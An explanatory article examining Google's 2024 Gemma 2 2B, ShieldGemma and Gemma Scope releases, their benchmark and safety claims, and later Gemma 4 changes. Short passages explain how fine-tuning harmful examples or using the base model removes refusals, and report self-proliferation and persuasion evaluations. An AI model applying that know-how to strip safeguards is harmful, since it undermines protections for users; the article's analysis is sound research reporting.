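# Google's "Smaller, Safer, More Transparent" announcement of Gemma 2 2B, ShieldGemma and Gemma Scope

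## What did Google announce, and how did it fit its open-model strategy?

Gemma is a family of language models from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that anyone can download for free. A language model continues a text one small piece, or token, at a time. Its output depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts. Google publishes Gemma's weights, but it keeps those of its larger Gemini models on its own servers and sells access to the models. The first Gemma models appeared in February 2024, and the second generation, Gemma 2, followed in June.

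On 31 July 2024, Google announced three additions to Gemma 2 in *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* (Nanda, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), a post on the Google Developers Blog. Gemma 2 2B is a language model small enough to run on a laptop. It learned by distillation, which trains a model to match the probabilities that a larger model gives to each possible next token. ShieldGemma is a set of safety classifiers that estimate whether a prompt or response breaks a stated policy on hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit text or dangerous content. Gemma Scope is a set of tools for interpretability, the study of how a trained model works inside. It consists of sparse autoencoders, small networks that take the numbers a model computes while processing text and express them as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

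Interpretability researchers Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum signed the post with product manager Ludovic Peran and Kathleen Kenealy, a research engineer and one of Gemma 2's technical leads. Near the top, they say the three releases together let people "confidently deploy powerful AI responsibly, right on device".

The releases contribute unequally to that promise. A developer can run Gemma 2 2B on a device with the smallest ShieldGemma beside it, but this needs memory for a second model of about the same size. Nanda and colleagues recommend the two larger classifiers for offline work, where delay matters less. Gemma Scope is for people studying the model, not for use in a finished app. Google's marketing soon emphasized the small model. The August issue of Google for Developers' *Newsletter* (2024) carried the item under the heading "Build AI responsibly with Gemma 2 2B" and presented the classifiers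 and interpretability tools as things to use with it.

### What the title promised

Each part of the title corresponds to one release. "Smaller" refers to Gemma 2 2B; the other Gemma 2 models have 9 and 27 billion parameters. (Hugging Face's *Google releases Gemma 2 2B, ShieldGemma and Gemma Scope* gives the 2B model's actual size as 2.6 billion.) "Safer" refers mainly to ShieldGemma, though Google also credits the small model with "built-in safety advancements". "More transparent" refers to Gemma Scope.

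Transparency here means that outsiders can study the model's internals, not that Google disclosed its training data. According to the technical report, *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, 2024), Google trained the 27B model on 13 trillion tokens, the 9B on 8 trillion and the 2B on 2 trillion. The data was mostly English and came from sources that include web documents, code and science articles. The report names no dataset for this main stage of training and gives no proportions. For the later stage, which teaches the model to hold a conversation, it names one public source, the user prompts in a collection of chatbot conversations. A researcher can therefore use Gemma Scope to look for a direction inside Gemma 2 that responds to medical text, but cannot find out which medical texts Google used.

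The title also doesn't say what the models are safer and more transparent than, and reporters supplied their own comparisons. SiliconANGLE's *Google's lightweight Gemma LLMs get smaller* (2024) compares them with "many of their peers". TechCrunch's reporter wrote "than most" and added "a bold claim, to be sure", in a story that also ran as The Catalyst Online's *Google releases new 'open' AI models with a focus on safety*. Other coverage mostly repeated the announcement. The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launches 2B parameter Gemma 2 model* (2024) attributes the claim of "outsized results" for the small model to DeepMind, and ETCentric's *Latest Gemma 2 Models Emphasize Security and Performance* reprints in full the sentence about deploying AI on device, next to VentureBeat's praise for the model.

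### Open weights, and why nobody can recall them

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, whether or not its licence is open source or its training data is public. This limits what a developer can do about misuse. A company that runs a model on its own machines can see and filter prompts, close accounts, fix faults quickly or switch the model off. But people who download Gemma can run it without Google's machines, so Google can't see or filter their prompts. Google can remove its download page, but existing copies will still work. The Gemma Team acknowledges this in *Gemma 2*, citing the "inherent risk to an irreversible release".

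Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune them, which means training the model further on examples they choose. The Gemma Team's example of a good use is Navarasa 2.0, a version of Gemma that outside developers tuned for 15 Indian languages. Fine-tuning on other examples can weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

Google publishes each Gemma model in two versions, base and instruction-tuned. The base model is trained only to predict text. Google filters some harmful and personal material out of its training data but does not train it to refuse requests. The instruction-tuned model is the base model after further training, first on sample answers and then with rewards for the kind of answer that human raters prefer, so that it follows requests and refuses harmful ones. Because the base version is also public, someone who wants a Gemma model without refusals can use it instead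 of removing them from the instruction-tuned version. The base model is clumsier to use, however, because it tends to continue a question rather than answer it.

Gemma Scope depends on the same openness. To read a model's internal activations, researchers have to run the model on a machine where they can access them, which outsiders can do with Gemma but not with Gemini.

### Google's approach up to July 2024

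Google released the first Gemma models on 21 February 2024 together with the Responsible Generative AI Toolkit, a collection of guidance and software for developers who build on them. Anne Bertucio of Google's open-source office and Helen King of Google DeepMind wrote in *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024) that Google had held Gemma to a higher standard in tests for abuse and harm than its proprietary models, because fewer protections exist once an open model is released. Tris Warkentin of Google DeepMind also told Fortune (2024) that Gemma's safety testing had gone further than Gemini's, since people can do more to get round the guardrails of an open model.

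Google again paired models with safety tools in May, when it previewed the second generation in a post titled *Introducing PaliGemma, Gemma 2, and an Upgraded Responsible AI Toolkit*. It released the 9B and 27B models in June. *Gemma 2* describes three pillars of the approach: safety mitigation during training, "robust and transparent" evaluation, and further development of the toolkit. Google provides the toolkit because, with an open model, responsibility for safety "also relies on downstream developers".

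ShieldGemma fits the toolkit pillar exactly. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers would put filters around it, and ShieldGemma provides those filters to anyone who deploys Gemma. Gemma Scope fits less well because it is a research tool. The Gemma Team does use the word "transparent" for its second pillar, but there it means reporting test results.

Each pillar becomes less effective once the weights are public. Fine-tuning can remove the safeguards added in training. Google's evaluations cover only the model it released, not the variants others make from it. The toolkit helps only developers who choose to use it. Together, the pillars help well-meaning developers keep their products from insulting or endangering users, but they offer very little protection against someone who wants to do harm.

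### The "negligible effect" argument

In its impact assessment, the Gemma Team lists deepfake imagery, disinformation and illegal material among the possible deliberate misuses. It concludes that the release would have a "negligible effect on the overall risk landscape" because many larger and more powerful open models already existed. The reasoning is that people looking for a model to misuse will take the most useful one available. If they can already download stronger models for free, and nobody can recall those either, a weaker one adds nothing to what they can do.

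The premise was true. Meta had released Llama 3.1, with up to 405 billion parameters, that same month. *Gemma 2* lists scores of 1262 for the largest Llama 3.1, 1218 for Gemma 2 27B and 1126 for Gemma 2 2B on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that scores models by people's votes between two anonymous answers. Votes on chat answers are a crude measure of the capacity to do harm, but it would be hard to argue that Gemma 2 2B was the most dangerous model available.

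The problem with this argument is that almost any developer can make it. If several companies kept releasing models, each a little stronger than its last but a little weaker than the current best, every release would pass the test and become part of the baseline for judging the next. The total risk could grow a great deal without any company being held responsible. Only the maker of the strongest open model has no stronger open model to point to, and even that company could point to closed models that anyone can pay to use. Google's wording for Gemma 1 allowed this comparison because it referred to larger systems that were already accessible, without limiting them to open ones.

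The comparison is also based only on capability, but other things may matter to a wrongdoer. Google advertised Gemma 2 2B as able to run cheaply on small hardware, which the largest Llama cannot do. This may appeal to a spammer who wants many copies at low cost and no hosting company watching. However, similar models were available. Llama 3 8B, which also fits on an ordinary computer, scored 1151 on the same leaderboard. The conclusion is therefore plausible for this release, but the argument is weak as a general policy because it would never rule out a release by a developer behind the leader.

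The Gemma Team says it had not yet received any reports of malicious use of Gemma. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because the team learns of misuse through a contact address, other developers and its own monitoring, none of which can reliably detect misuse of a copy on a private machine.

Google also had positive reasons for release. Bertucio and King point out that many AI safety tools are designed for models behind a controlled service that filters queries, and that developing tools for open models requires open models to work on. They expected wider access to help research and smaller developers, and they say that open technology is good for Google as well. TechCrunch's reporter saw Gemma as a bid for developers' goodwill. The political moment was also favourable. According to Best of AI's *Google releases new 'open' AI models with a focus on safety* (2024), a digest of the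 same story, the release came after the US Commerce Department had endorsed open models as a way to bring generative AI to smaller companies, researchers and nonprofits.

### From custom terms to an open-source licence

In 2024 Google was careful to call Gemma an "open model" rather than open source. Bertucio and King used the term for models whose weights are free to obtain but whose terms of use may restrict what people do with them. Gemma's terms allowed individuals, researchers and companies to use the models, pass them on and publish variants, including for commercial purposes, if they agreed to avoid the harmful uses set out in Google's prohibited-use policy. Open-source licences do not restrict what people use the software for. The SiliconANGLE story nevertheless calls the Gemma models "fully open-source", which it explains as meaning free to use.

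Google dropped its custom terms with the release of Gemma 4 on 2 April 2026. *Gemma 4* (2026), a post on Google's open-source blog, describes the new models as the first Gemmas released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, and gives autonomy, control and clarity as the reasons. Developers would no longer have to "navigate prescriptive terms of service". Apache 2.0 has no list of forbidden uses. The practical loss is probably modest, because although the old policy gave Google grounds to act against a company that openly broke it, Google had no way to notice what an anonymous user did in private.

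### How the framing changed after 2024

| Date | Release | Safety tools announced with it | Licence | Downloads so far, by Google's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Gemma 1 | Responsible Generative AI Toolkit | Gemma terms | – |
| June 2024 | Gemma 2 9B and 27B | Upgraded toolkit (previewed in May) | Gemma terms | – |
| July 2024 | Gemma 2 2B | ShieldGemma, Gemma Scope | Gemma terms | – |
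| March 2025 | Gemma 3 | ShieldGemma 2 | Gemma terms | Over 100 million |
| April 2026 | Gemma 4 | None named in the launch post | Apache 2.0 | Over 400 million |

For a while Google kept to the pattern of July 2024. In October 2024 it opened its Responsible Generative AI Toolkit to models from any developer and added SynthID Text, which watermarks generated text so that software can recognise it later (Mullins, 2024, *Evolving the Responsible Generative AI Toolkit with new tools for every LLM*). In 2025 it launched Gemma 3 together with ShieldGemma 2, a classifier for images (Farabet and Warkentin, 2025, *Introducing Gemma 3*). The announcement did not mention Gemma Scope. In it, Google said that it tests more capable models more intensively. Because Gemma 3 had better results in science and mathematics, Google tested whether it could help someone make harmful substances, and the tests indicated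 a low risk.

By contrast, the trust and safety passage in Google's launch post *Gemma 4* is about infrastructure security and addresses "enterprises and sovereign organizations". Google names neither ShieldGemma nor Gemma Scope in the post, in the model card (Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*) or in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). The model card and the report do refer developers to the toolkit, and Google listed ShieldGemma under safeguards on the toolkit's page before Gemma 4 came out. So the classifiers were still part of Google's guidance, but developers had to look for them. Google still uses the word "responsible" in a slogan, "Build responsible AI applications at scale", which appears under the family's name in the site menu on Google DeepMind's *Gemma* page.

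Google has also changed how it describes its testing. In 2024 it said it held Gemma to a higher standard than its proprietary models. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* says that Gemma 4 undergoes "the same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini models". Google no longer claims to take extra caution with open weights, but it may not be testing Gemma any less than before, since its tests for Gemini may have grown.

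The Gemma Team also no longer makes the "negligible effect" argument, although it still could. On the June 2026 leaderboard that the team reproduces, seven entries for other open-weight models rank above Gemma 4 31B, all from models with at least 744 billion parameters. The team instead commits to sharing models only when the benefits "significantly outweigh foreseeable risks". This standard is better in one respect, because it is based on the release itself rather than on what competitors have done. The team does not explain how it weighed the benefits against the risks.

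Google now discloses a little more about its training data, under legal pressure. European Union law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and Google's summary for Gemma 4 is dated 31 July 2026, two years after the announcement of Gemma Scope. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) states that the company used Gemini 3 models to generate synthetic training data and that it trains AI models on data from users of its products, such as chats with Gemini Apps. In the field for the most relevant domain names crawled, Google wrote "publicly available websites across educational, government, legal, and research sectors" and named no domain. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, which grades such summaries, gave the document 88.89 for transparency and 65.79 for usefulness in *Gemma 4* (2026), with lower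 scores on both for the general information section.

On 20 August 2026, Farabet and Lacombe (2026) announced in *Inside the Gemmaverse* that Gemma had passed one billion downloads. Google had counted a little over 400 million in early April, so more than half of all Gemma downloads came in the five months after it dropped the prohibited-use policy for its newest models. These figures don't measure the number of users, since one team may download the same file many times.

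## How capable and how safe is Gemma 2 2B?

Gemma 2 2B performed well for its size in 2024, and human raters judged its answers safer than those of a larger, older Gemma model. But its advertised lead over GPT-3.5 was within the margin of error, and on two standard tests it produced more toxic text than the model it replaced.

### How a small model learns from a large one

A language model usually learns by predicting the next token of a real text. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and training compares these probabilities with the one token that came next. The loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token.

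Distillation instead compares the probabilities of the small model, or student, with those of the larger model, or teacher. *Gemma 2* defines the loss at each point in the text as:

loss = sum over all tokens x of −P_teacher(x) × log P_student(x)

Suppose the text so far is "She poured the tea into the" and only three tokens could follow. The last two columns below show how strongly each method pushes the student's score for a token up or down if the real text continues with "cup".

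| Next token | Teacher | Student | Contribution to distillation loss | Push in ordinary training | Push in distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.42 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| mug | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.36 | −0.3 | 0 |
| pot | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.16 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

The loss is about 0.94, and its minimum is about 0.90, when the student matches the teacher exactly. Ordinary training treats "mug" as wrong because the author wrote "cup". Distillation lowers the probability of "pot" but leaves "mug" unchanged, because the student already gives it the same probability as the teacher does. The student therefore learns from all three tokens, and so learns more from the same amount of text.

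To measure the benefit of distillation, the Gemma Team trained a 2B model on 500 billion tokens, once from scratch and once by distillation from a 7B teacher. The model averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks when trained from scratch and 67.7 when distilled. The team also compared the two methods on models with 200 million, 400 million and 1 billion parameters. At each size, distillation lowered perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, by two points (from 17 to 15 for the largest).

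According to the technical report, 500 billion tokens is ten times the most efficient amount of training data for a model of this size. Google trained the released model on 2 trillion tokens, about forty times the most efficient amount, and accepted the extra training cost to get a better model that is still cheap to run.

The technical report does not name the 2B model's teacher. It implies that the 27B model was the teacher for the 9B, but describes the 2B's teacher only as a large language model. Nanda and colleagues refer to "larger models". A larger model also generated most of the sample answers used in the later conversational training. Outsiders therefore can't tell which of the 2B model's behaviors came from its teacher.

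### What the benchmarks show

The base version of Gemma 2 2B scored 52.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and professional subjects, compared with 42.3 for Gemma 1 2B. Guessing would score about 25. Gemma 2 2B scored 24.3 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 15.1 for Gemma 1 2B. The average over all the benchmarks in *Gemma 2* rose less, from 44.2 to 48.7, and the score on one of the two programming tests fell slightly.

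The Gemma Team takes this as confirmation that distillation works, because the older model had trained on more text (3 trillion tokens). But Google also changed the architecture, for example by making the network deeper. The 500-billion-token experiment is better evidence because only the training method differed.

Nanda and colleagues also call the model best in class for its size. The benchmark table can't confirm this, because it includes only one other model of similar size, Gemma 1 2B. The other rivals, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, are much larger and score higher on MMLU, at 62.5 and 66.6.

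Google also asked people to talk with the instruction-tuned model, following 500 scenarios such as making a plan or learning something new. They rated their satisfaction at 3.64 out of 5, compared with 3.32 for the older Gemma 1.1 7B and 4.20 for Gemma 2 27B. In a separate test, Gemma 2 2B followed every instruction in only 26.5% of prompts, about the same as Gemma 1.1 7B (24.3%), so it was unreliable for tasks with several requirements.

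### Did it beat GPT-3.5?

The best-known claim in the announcement is that Gemma 2 2B "surpasses all GPT-3.5 models" on Chatbot Arena. GPT-3.5 is the family of OpenAI models behind the first version of ChatGPT. *Gemma 2* includes an extract from the leaderboard, in which the 2B model has 1126 points, with a 95% confidence interval of ±10. The only GPT-3.5 model listed, GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613, has 1116 points, with an interval of +3/−4, so the two intervals overlap.

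If the errors in the two scores are independent, Gemma 2 2B's 10-point lead over GPT-3.5 has a margin of error of just over 10 points. Gemma 2 2B was probably ahead, but there were too few votes to be sure. Even a real 10-point lead would be very small, since it corresponds to winning about 51% of direct comparisons. Google could safely have claimed that Gemma 2 2B matched GPT-3.5, which was still impressive in 2024 for a model that runs on a laptop.

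The Arena turns visitors' votes into scores by fitting a statistical model called Bradley-Terry, which gives each AI model a strength and assumes that a model of strength A beats one of strength B with probability A ÷ (A + B). The Arena can then rank models that were never compared directly, provided that the comparisons it does have are representative.

A vote records which answer a visitor preferred, and that answer may not be correct or safe. The visitors are also not typical users. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) note that the visitors lean towards software developers, and that a sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about Star Trek and none mentioning Chaucer. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models can become too closely fitted to the formats and topics popular with these visitors.

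Gemma 2 was trained on some such material. The public prompts that Google used in the conversational stage of training came from LMSYS-chat-1M, a dataset from LMSYS, the organisation that ran the Arena. Google did not use the dataset's answers. It disclosed all this, and training on realistic questions is a sensible way to build a chatbot, but the prompts may have helped the model more on the Arena than elsewhere.

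Singh and colleagues tested how much training on Arena data can help a model. Most of them work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. They trained three copies of a 7B model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples drawn from the Arena. On ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B. Their MMLU scores did not improve (66.5, 64.4 and 65.9), so the gain was specific to Arena-style questions.

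LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard uses an AI model as its judge, with no human votes. That is a fair objection to treating the result as a gain in Arena score. The experiment is still good evidence that Arena data can raise performance on Arena-style prompts without raising general knowledge. But we can't infer from it how many points Gemma 2 2B gained, particularly as Google used only the prompts.

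Singh and colleagues' other main criticism is that private testing let some companies enter several unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best one. Because every score contains some luck, the highest of several tends to be too high. Two identical copies of one model that the team entered scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena replies that this difference is within the confidence intervals. That is true, but choosing the best result can mislead because scores vary this much by chance.

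The two sides disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' simulation is a poor guide because they report its result inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena says the simulation's variance was arbitrary and puts the real effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. It also says any developer may test privately, and it promised to mark some scores as provisional.

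Even LMArena's figure of 11 points would be enough to account for Gemma 2 2B's entire lead over GPT-3.5. But there is no evidence that Google picked this model from several private entries. Singh and colleagues tracked private tests only from January to March 2025. They found ten Google models in that period, most of them versions of Gemini and one a Gemma.

### Did safety improve?

Google's best evidence for "built-in safety advancements" is a comparison with GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's strongest models. Human raters compared the two models' answers to a set of safety prompts. *Gemma 2* reports that Gemma 2 2B won 53% of the comparisons, tied 9% and lost 38%, which gives a score of 57.5% if a tie counts as half a win. Gemma 1.1 7B scored 42.8% against GPT-4o. The larger Gemma 2 models scored 57.8% and 55%, so Gemma 2 2B was about as safe as they were on this measure.

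These results show a clear improvement over the older Gemma. They are weaker evidence that Gemma 2 2B was safer than GPT-4o in general, because Google chose the prompts and a model can score well by refusing many requests. The technical report does not include how often Gemma 2 refuses harmless requests.

Public benchmarks allow a comparison with the previous small model, and here the results are mixed.

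| Test | What the score measures | Better score | Gemma 1.1 2B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, ambiguous | Avoiding stereotypes when the passage does not give the answer | Higher | 58.97 | 83.20 |
| BBQ, disambiguated | Answering correctly when the passage does give the answer | Higher | 53.90 | 69.31 |
| Winogender | Working out whom a pronoun refers to, without relying on gender stereotypes | Higher | 50.14 | 52.91 |
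| TruthfulQA | Truthful answers to questions that invite common misconceptions | Higher | 44.24 | 43.72 |
| RealToxicity | Average toxicity of the model's text | Lower | 7.03 | 8.16 |
| Toxigen | Average toxicity on prompts about minority groups | Lower | 29.64 | 48.32 |

An ambiguous BBQ question might mention an old man and a young man and ask which of them is bad with phones. The right answer is that the passage does not say. Gemma 2 2B gives such answers far more often than its predecessor. (Google's *Model Page* repeats the 83.20 but says that the prompt included one worked example, whereas the technical report says four.)

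The increase in toxicity is small on RealToxicity but large on Toxigen, where Gemma 2 2B has the worst score of the five Gemma models Google compared. This is compatible with the human ratings, because a model can learn to decline a request for dangerous instructions and still continue a hostile passage in the same tone. Google's claim is therefore justified for bias and harmful requests, but not for toxic language.

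Automated safety tests are also hard to interpret for small models, because a very weak model can look safe by failing to give any useful answer, harmful or not. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) covers 26 models with up to 4 billion parameters and gives 1 point for a safe refusal, 0.5 for an ambiguous answer and 0 for a harmful one. On the AirBench test, GPT-2 Small, an early model with no safety training, averaged 0.59, while Gemma 3 1B averaged 0.51. But 69% of GPT-2's answers were ambiguous, and after an adjustment for ambiguity, its score fell to 0.18 and Gemma's to 0.31.

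For more extreme dangers, the Gemma Team reports results on hacking, self-proliferation (copying itself to other machines and obtaining resources) and persuasion only for the 27B model. That model solved 34 of 76 easier hacking challenges but only 1 of 13 in Google's harder set, and it completed none of ten self-proliferation tasks. It was better at building rapport, with 80% of participants in a role-played chat saying they felt a personal connection. The 2B model would probably do no better on the technical tasks, given its lower benchmark scores, but its ability to build rapport is harder to predict from its size.

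### Running the model on a device

The 2.6 billion parameters of Gemma 2 2B take up 5.2 GB of memory at two bytes each. The model also stores intermediate results for the conversation so far, which add about 0.65 GB at the maximum length of 8,192 tokens, based on the dimensions given in *Gemma 2*. This fits on a laptop but leaves little room on many phones. Developers can compress the model by quantisation, which stores each parameter less precisely. At four bits each, the parameters take up 1.3 GB, but the model's quality drops somewhat.

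A model that runs on the user's device can answer without an internet connection and without sending the prompt to a server. *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone* (Bonggolto, 2026) describes Google making this case for a version of Gemma 4 built for its Pixel phones. But the privacy benefit depends on the app, which can run the model locally and still upload the conversation.

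Local use also makes faults harder to correct. Google can't see the conversations, so it depends on users to report problems. If it trains a better version, each app developer has to adopt it and each user has to install the update.

### How durable is the safety training?

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when nobody intends it to. A model's tendency to refuse depends on the same parameters as its other abilities, so Google can't lock it separately. Fine-tuning adjusts those parameters to fit new examples, and if the examples contain no refusals, nothing in the training rewards the model for continuing to refuse. An attacker can exploit this by fine-tuning the model on harmful requests paired with helpful answers. A company can cause a milder version of the problem by accident when it tunes a model on ordinary customer-service conversations.

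Fine-tuning a small model takes little compute. Google's launch post for Gemma 4 suggests that developers could fine-tune those models on "even your gaming GPU". The 57.5% safety score applies only to Gemma 2 2B as Google released it, so developers who fine-tune it need to test its safety again.

### Small models in 2026

Google's nearest current equivalent is Gemma 4 E2B. The "E" stands for "effective". The model has 5.1 billion parameters, but Google DeepMind counts only 2.3 billion as effective because most of the rest are in lookup tables that store numbers for each token. It accepts images and audio as well as text and can handle 128,000 tokens at once, sixteen times as many as Gemma 2 2B.

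The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* says that E2B roughly matches Gemma 3 27B, Google's largest open model of 2025. The two models have different strengths:

| Test | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (harder exam questions) | 60.0 | 67.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 43.4 | 42.4 |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 37.5 | 20.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 44.0 | 29.1 |

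E2B does better in mathematics and programming and worse on MMLU Pro, which relies more on stored knowledge. This is probably partly because E2B writes out its reasoning before it answers, while Google DeepMind's model card lists the Gemma 3 scores as "no think". Writing out the reasoning takes extra time, which matters on a phone. E2B is also far behind the largest Gemma 4 model, which scores 89.2 on AIME and 84.3 on GPQA Diamond, but it is a large improvement on Gemma 2 2B. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B only 15.6 on MMLU Pro and 24.7 on GPQA Diamond, where guessing would score about 25.

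E2B also needs less memory. Its effective parameters take 4.6 GB at two bytes each, and the technical report gives 0.8 GB for a compressed, text-only version. Google's *Gemma 4 QAT models* puts the compressed size at 1 GB. Google imitates the effects of compression during training so that the compressed model loses less quality. Chou and Chang (2026) say in *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* that the Gemma 4 models are also the basis for Gemini Nano 4, the next version of Google's built-in model for Android devices.

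E2B's safety is harder to assess than Gemma 2 2B's. The Gemma Team reports "major improvements" over earlier Gemma models in every category of content safety, with few policy violations at any size and few unjustified refusals, but gives no figures. Google has published no toxicity score for E2B, so it is unclear whether the model corrected Gemma 2 2B's weakness on Toxigen.

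## How does ShieldGemma detect harmful text, and did it lead its field?

Fine-tuning a model can weaken its refusals, but it doesn't affect a separate classifier such as ShieldGemma. In July 2024 ShieldGemma scored better on average than older rivals on two public tests, although Google used a method that favoured it and left out Meta's newest classifier. By 2026 newer open classifiers outperformed it in most outside comparisons, and Google had not updated the text version.

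### One classification, step by step

ShieldGemma comes in three sizes (2B, 9B and 27B), each fine-tuned from the Gemma 2 model of that size. It is a language model, so it classifies text by predicting a token. As *ShieldGemma* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains, a developer's software places the user's prompt in a template that tells the model it is a policy expert, states one policy and asks whether the prompt violates it. The answer must start with Yes or No. The hate speech policy, for example, forbids prompts that contain or seek content promoting hate based on race, religion, disability and similar attributes. A second template, for checking a chatbot's response, includes the prompt as context but asks only about the response.

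The software reads the probabilities that the model gives to Yes and No as its first token, and converts them into a score:

score = (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

LL is the log likelihood, the natural logarithm of the token's probability. The settings T and α control how extreme the scores are. Google used T = 1 and α = 0 in its tests, which reduces the formula to P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

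Suppose the model gives Yes a probability of 0.30 and No a probability of 0.60, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens. The score is 0.30 / 0.90, or 0.33. A developer who blocks scores above 0.3 would stop this message, but one who blocks only scores above 0.5 would let it through. Raising T or α moves the score towards 0.5. Raising T from 1 to 2 would make it 0.41, while raising α from 0 to 0.1 instead would make it 0.36.

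Each classification covers one policy, so checking both the prompt and the response for four harms takes eight classifications. *AERIC* (2026) ran the 9B model once per policy and kept the highest of the four scores. It also used the model to monitor responses as a chatbot wrote them, checking every eight tokens. At four classifications per check, a 400-token response needs 200.

Developers can save some of this work when checking prompts, because the template puts the user's text before the policy. Software can process the text once and reuse the result for all four policies. The template for checking responses puts the policy before the response, so the model has to process the response again for each policy. On a phone or laptop, fitting a second model in memory is still the harder constraint.

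Zeng and colleagues strongly advise developers to use ShieldGemma only for Yes/No scores. It can write text like any other language model, but Google gave it no additional safety training for conversation, so it may produce harmful text in a chat.

The classifier also depends on the exact wording of the policy. Google at first published only the hate speech wording, and added the rest to the model cards after AmenRa asked for it in a Hugging Face post, *Policy rules definition*.

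### How Google made the training data

Real conversations contain few harmful examples and raise privacy concerns, so Google relied mainly on synthetic text in English. Gemini listed harmful topics and kinds of writing, such as emails and tweets, and a language model then wrote prompts for different combinations. For example, the combination of chefs, stereotypes, a report and the UK produced a request for a report on how "hot-headed, temperamental, and bossy" head chefs are.

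This process produced 50,000 prompts and 50,000 pairs of prompts and responses. Google generated another 20,000 examples by having one model criticise batches of the data and another write more varied or harder examples. It also added 14,000 examples from a public Anthropic dataset of conversations, for a total of about 134,000.

Google reduced these to 15,000 before having people label them. It used the first Gemma model to estimate the probability that each example broke a policy, and mostly chose examples with estimates close to 0.5, where the model was least certain. It also grouped similar examples and drew from each group in turn to avoid near-duplicates. Three raters labelled each example, and the majority decided. Human labels were necessary because a model that is asked for a hateful prompt may write a harmless one.

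Google used 10,500 of the labelled examples for training and kept 4,500 for testing. To teach the classifier to judge a statement the same way whichever group it mentions, Google then expanded the training set by swapping identity terms, for example replacing "Japanese" with another nationality, and giving the new example the same label. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict may still change with the group. Google gives no figure for this in the model card and states only that the models "met internal guidelines".

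### Was it industry-leading in July 2024?

Nanda and colleagues called the ShieldGemma models "the industry-leading safety classifiers". The evidence comes from Zeng and colleagues, who compared the models with Llama Guard (Meta's safety classifier), WildGuard (from the research institute Ai2), OpenAI's moderation service and GPT-4.

"ShieldGemma: Generative AI Content Moderation Based on Gemma" reports two scores, F1 and AU-PRC. Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages are harmful, and a classifier flags 120 messages, of which 80 are harmful. Its precision is 80/120, or 67%, and its recall is 80/100, or 80%. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 73 on a scale from 0 to 100. F1 depends on the threshold for flagging a message, but AU-PRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall, covers all thresholds and so measures how well the classifier ranks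 harmful messages above harmless ones.

The table gives the results on the two public test sets. OpenAI Moderation has 1,680 texts from the web, and ToxicChat has about 10,000 prompts to a chatbot.

| Classifier | OpenAI Moderation, F1 | OpenAI Moderation, AU-PRC | ToxicChat, F1 | ToxicChat, AU-PRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | 81.2 | 88.7 | 70.4 | 77.8 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 82.1 | 90.7 | 69.4 | 78.2 |
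| ShieldGemma 27B | 80.5 | 88.6 | 72.9 | 81.1 |
| Llama Guard 1 | 75.8 | 84.7 | 61.6 | 62.6 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 76.1 | – | 47.1 | – |
| WildGuard | 72.1 | – | 70.8 | – |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 79.0 | 85.6 | 25.4 | 58.8 |
| GPT-4 | 70.5 | – | 68.3 | – |

The headline gain of 10.8 points is the difference in average AU-PRC over the two tests between ShieldGemma 9B (84.45) and Llama Guard 1 (73.65). Most of the gap comes from ToxicChat, where ShieldGemma leads by 15.6 points, against 6.0 on OpenAI Moderation.

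In the abstract, Zeng and colleagues also report a gain of 4.3% over WildGuard. They list it beside the AU-PRC gain, but it is the difference in average F1 (75.75 versus 71.45). Their claim that all their models outperform all the baselines is wrong for ToxicChat, where WildGuard's F1 of 70.8 is higher than the 2B and 9B models' scores.

The F1 comparison also favours ShieldGemma. For classifiers that give probabilities, Google reports F1 at the threshold that works best on the test. WildGuard outputs only a label, so its score can't be raised this way. A developer has to choose a threshold before seeing the messages, and will usually do a little worse. Choosing the threshold using the test results could account for some of the 4.3-point difference.

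The other two test sets, one of prompts and one of responses, are Google's own. ShieldGemma leads on both, but Google drew them from the same mostly synthetic collection as the training data, with labels based on the same policies. Zeng and colleagues say this makes part of their comparison less favourable to GPT-4.

Developers gain little from the larger ShieldGemma models. On the public tests, the 9B and 27B average only 1.2 and 1.6 points higher in AU-PRC than the 2B, respectively, and the 2B and 9B have almost the same average F1. On Google's own prompts, the 27B has the lowest AU-PRC of the three.

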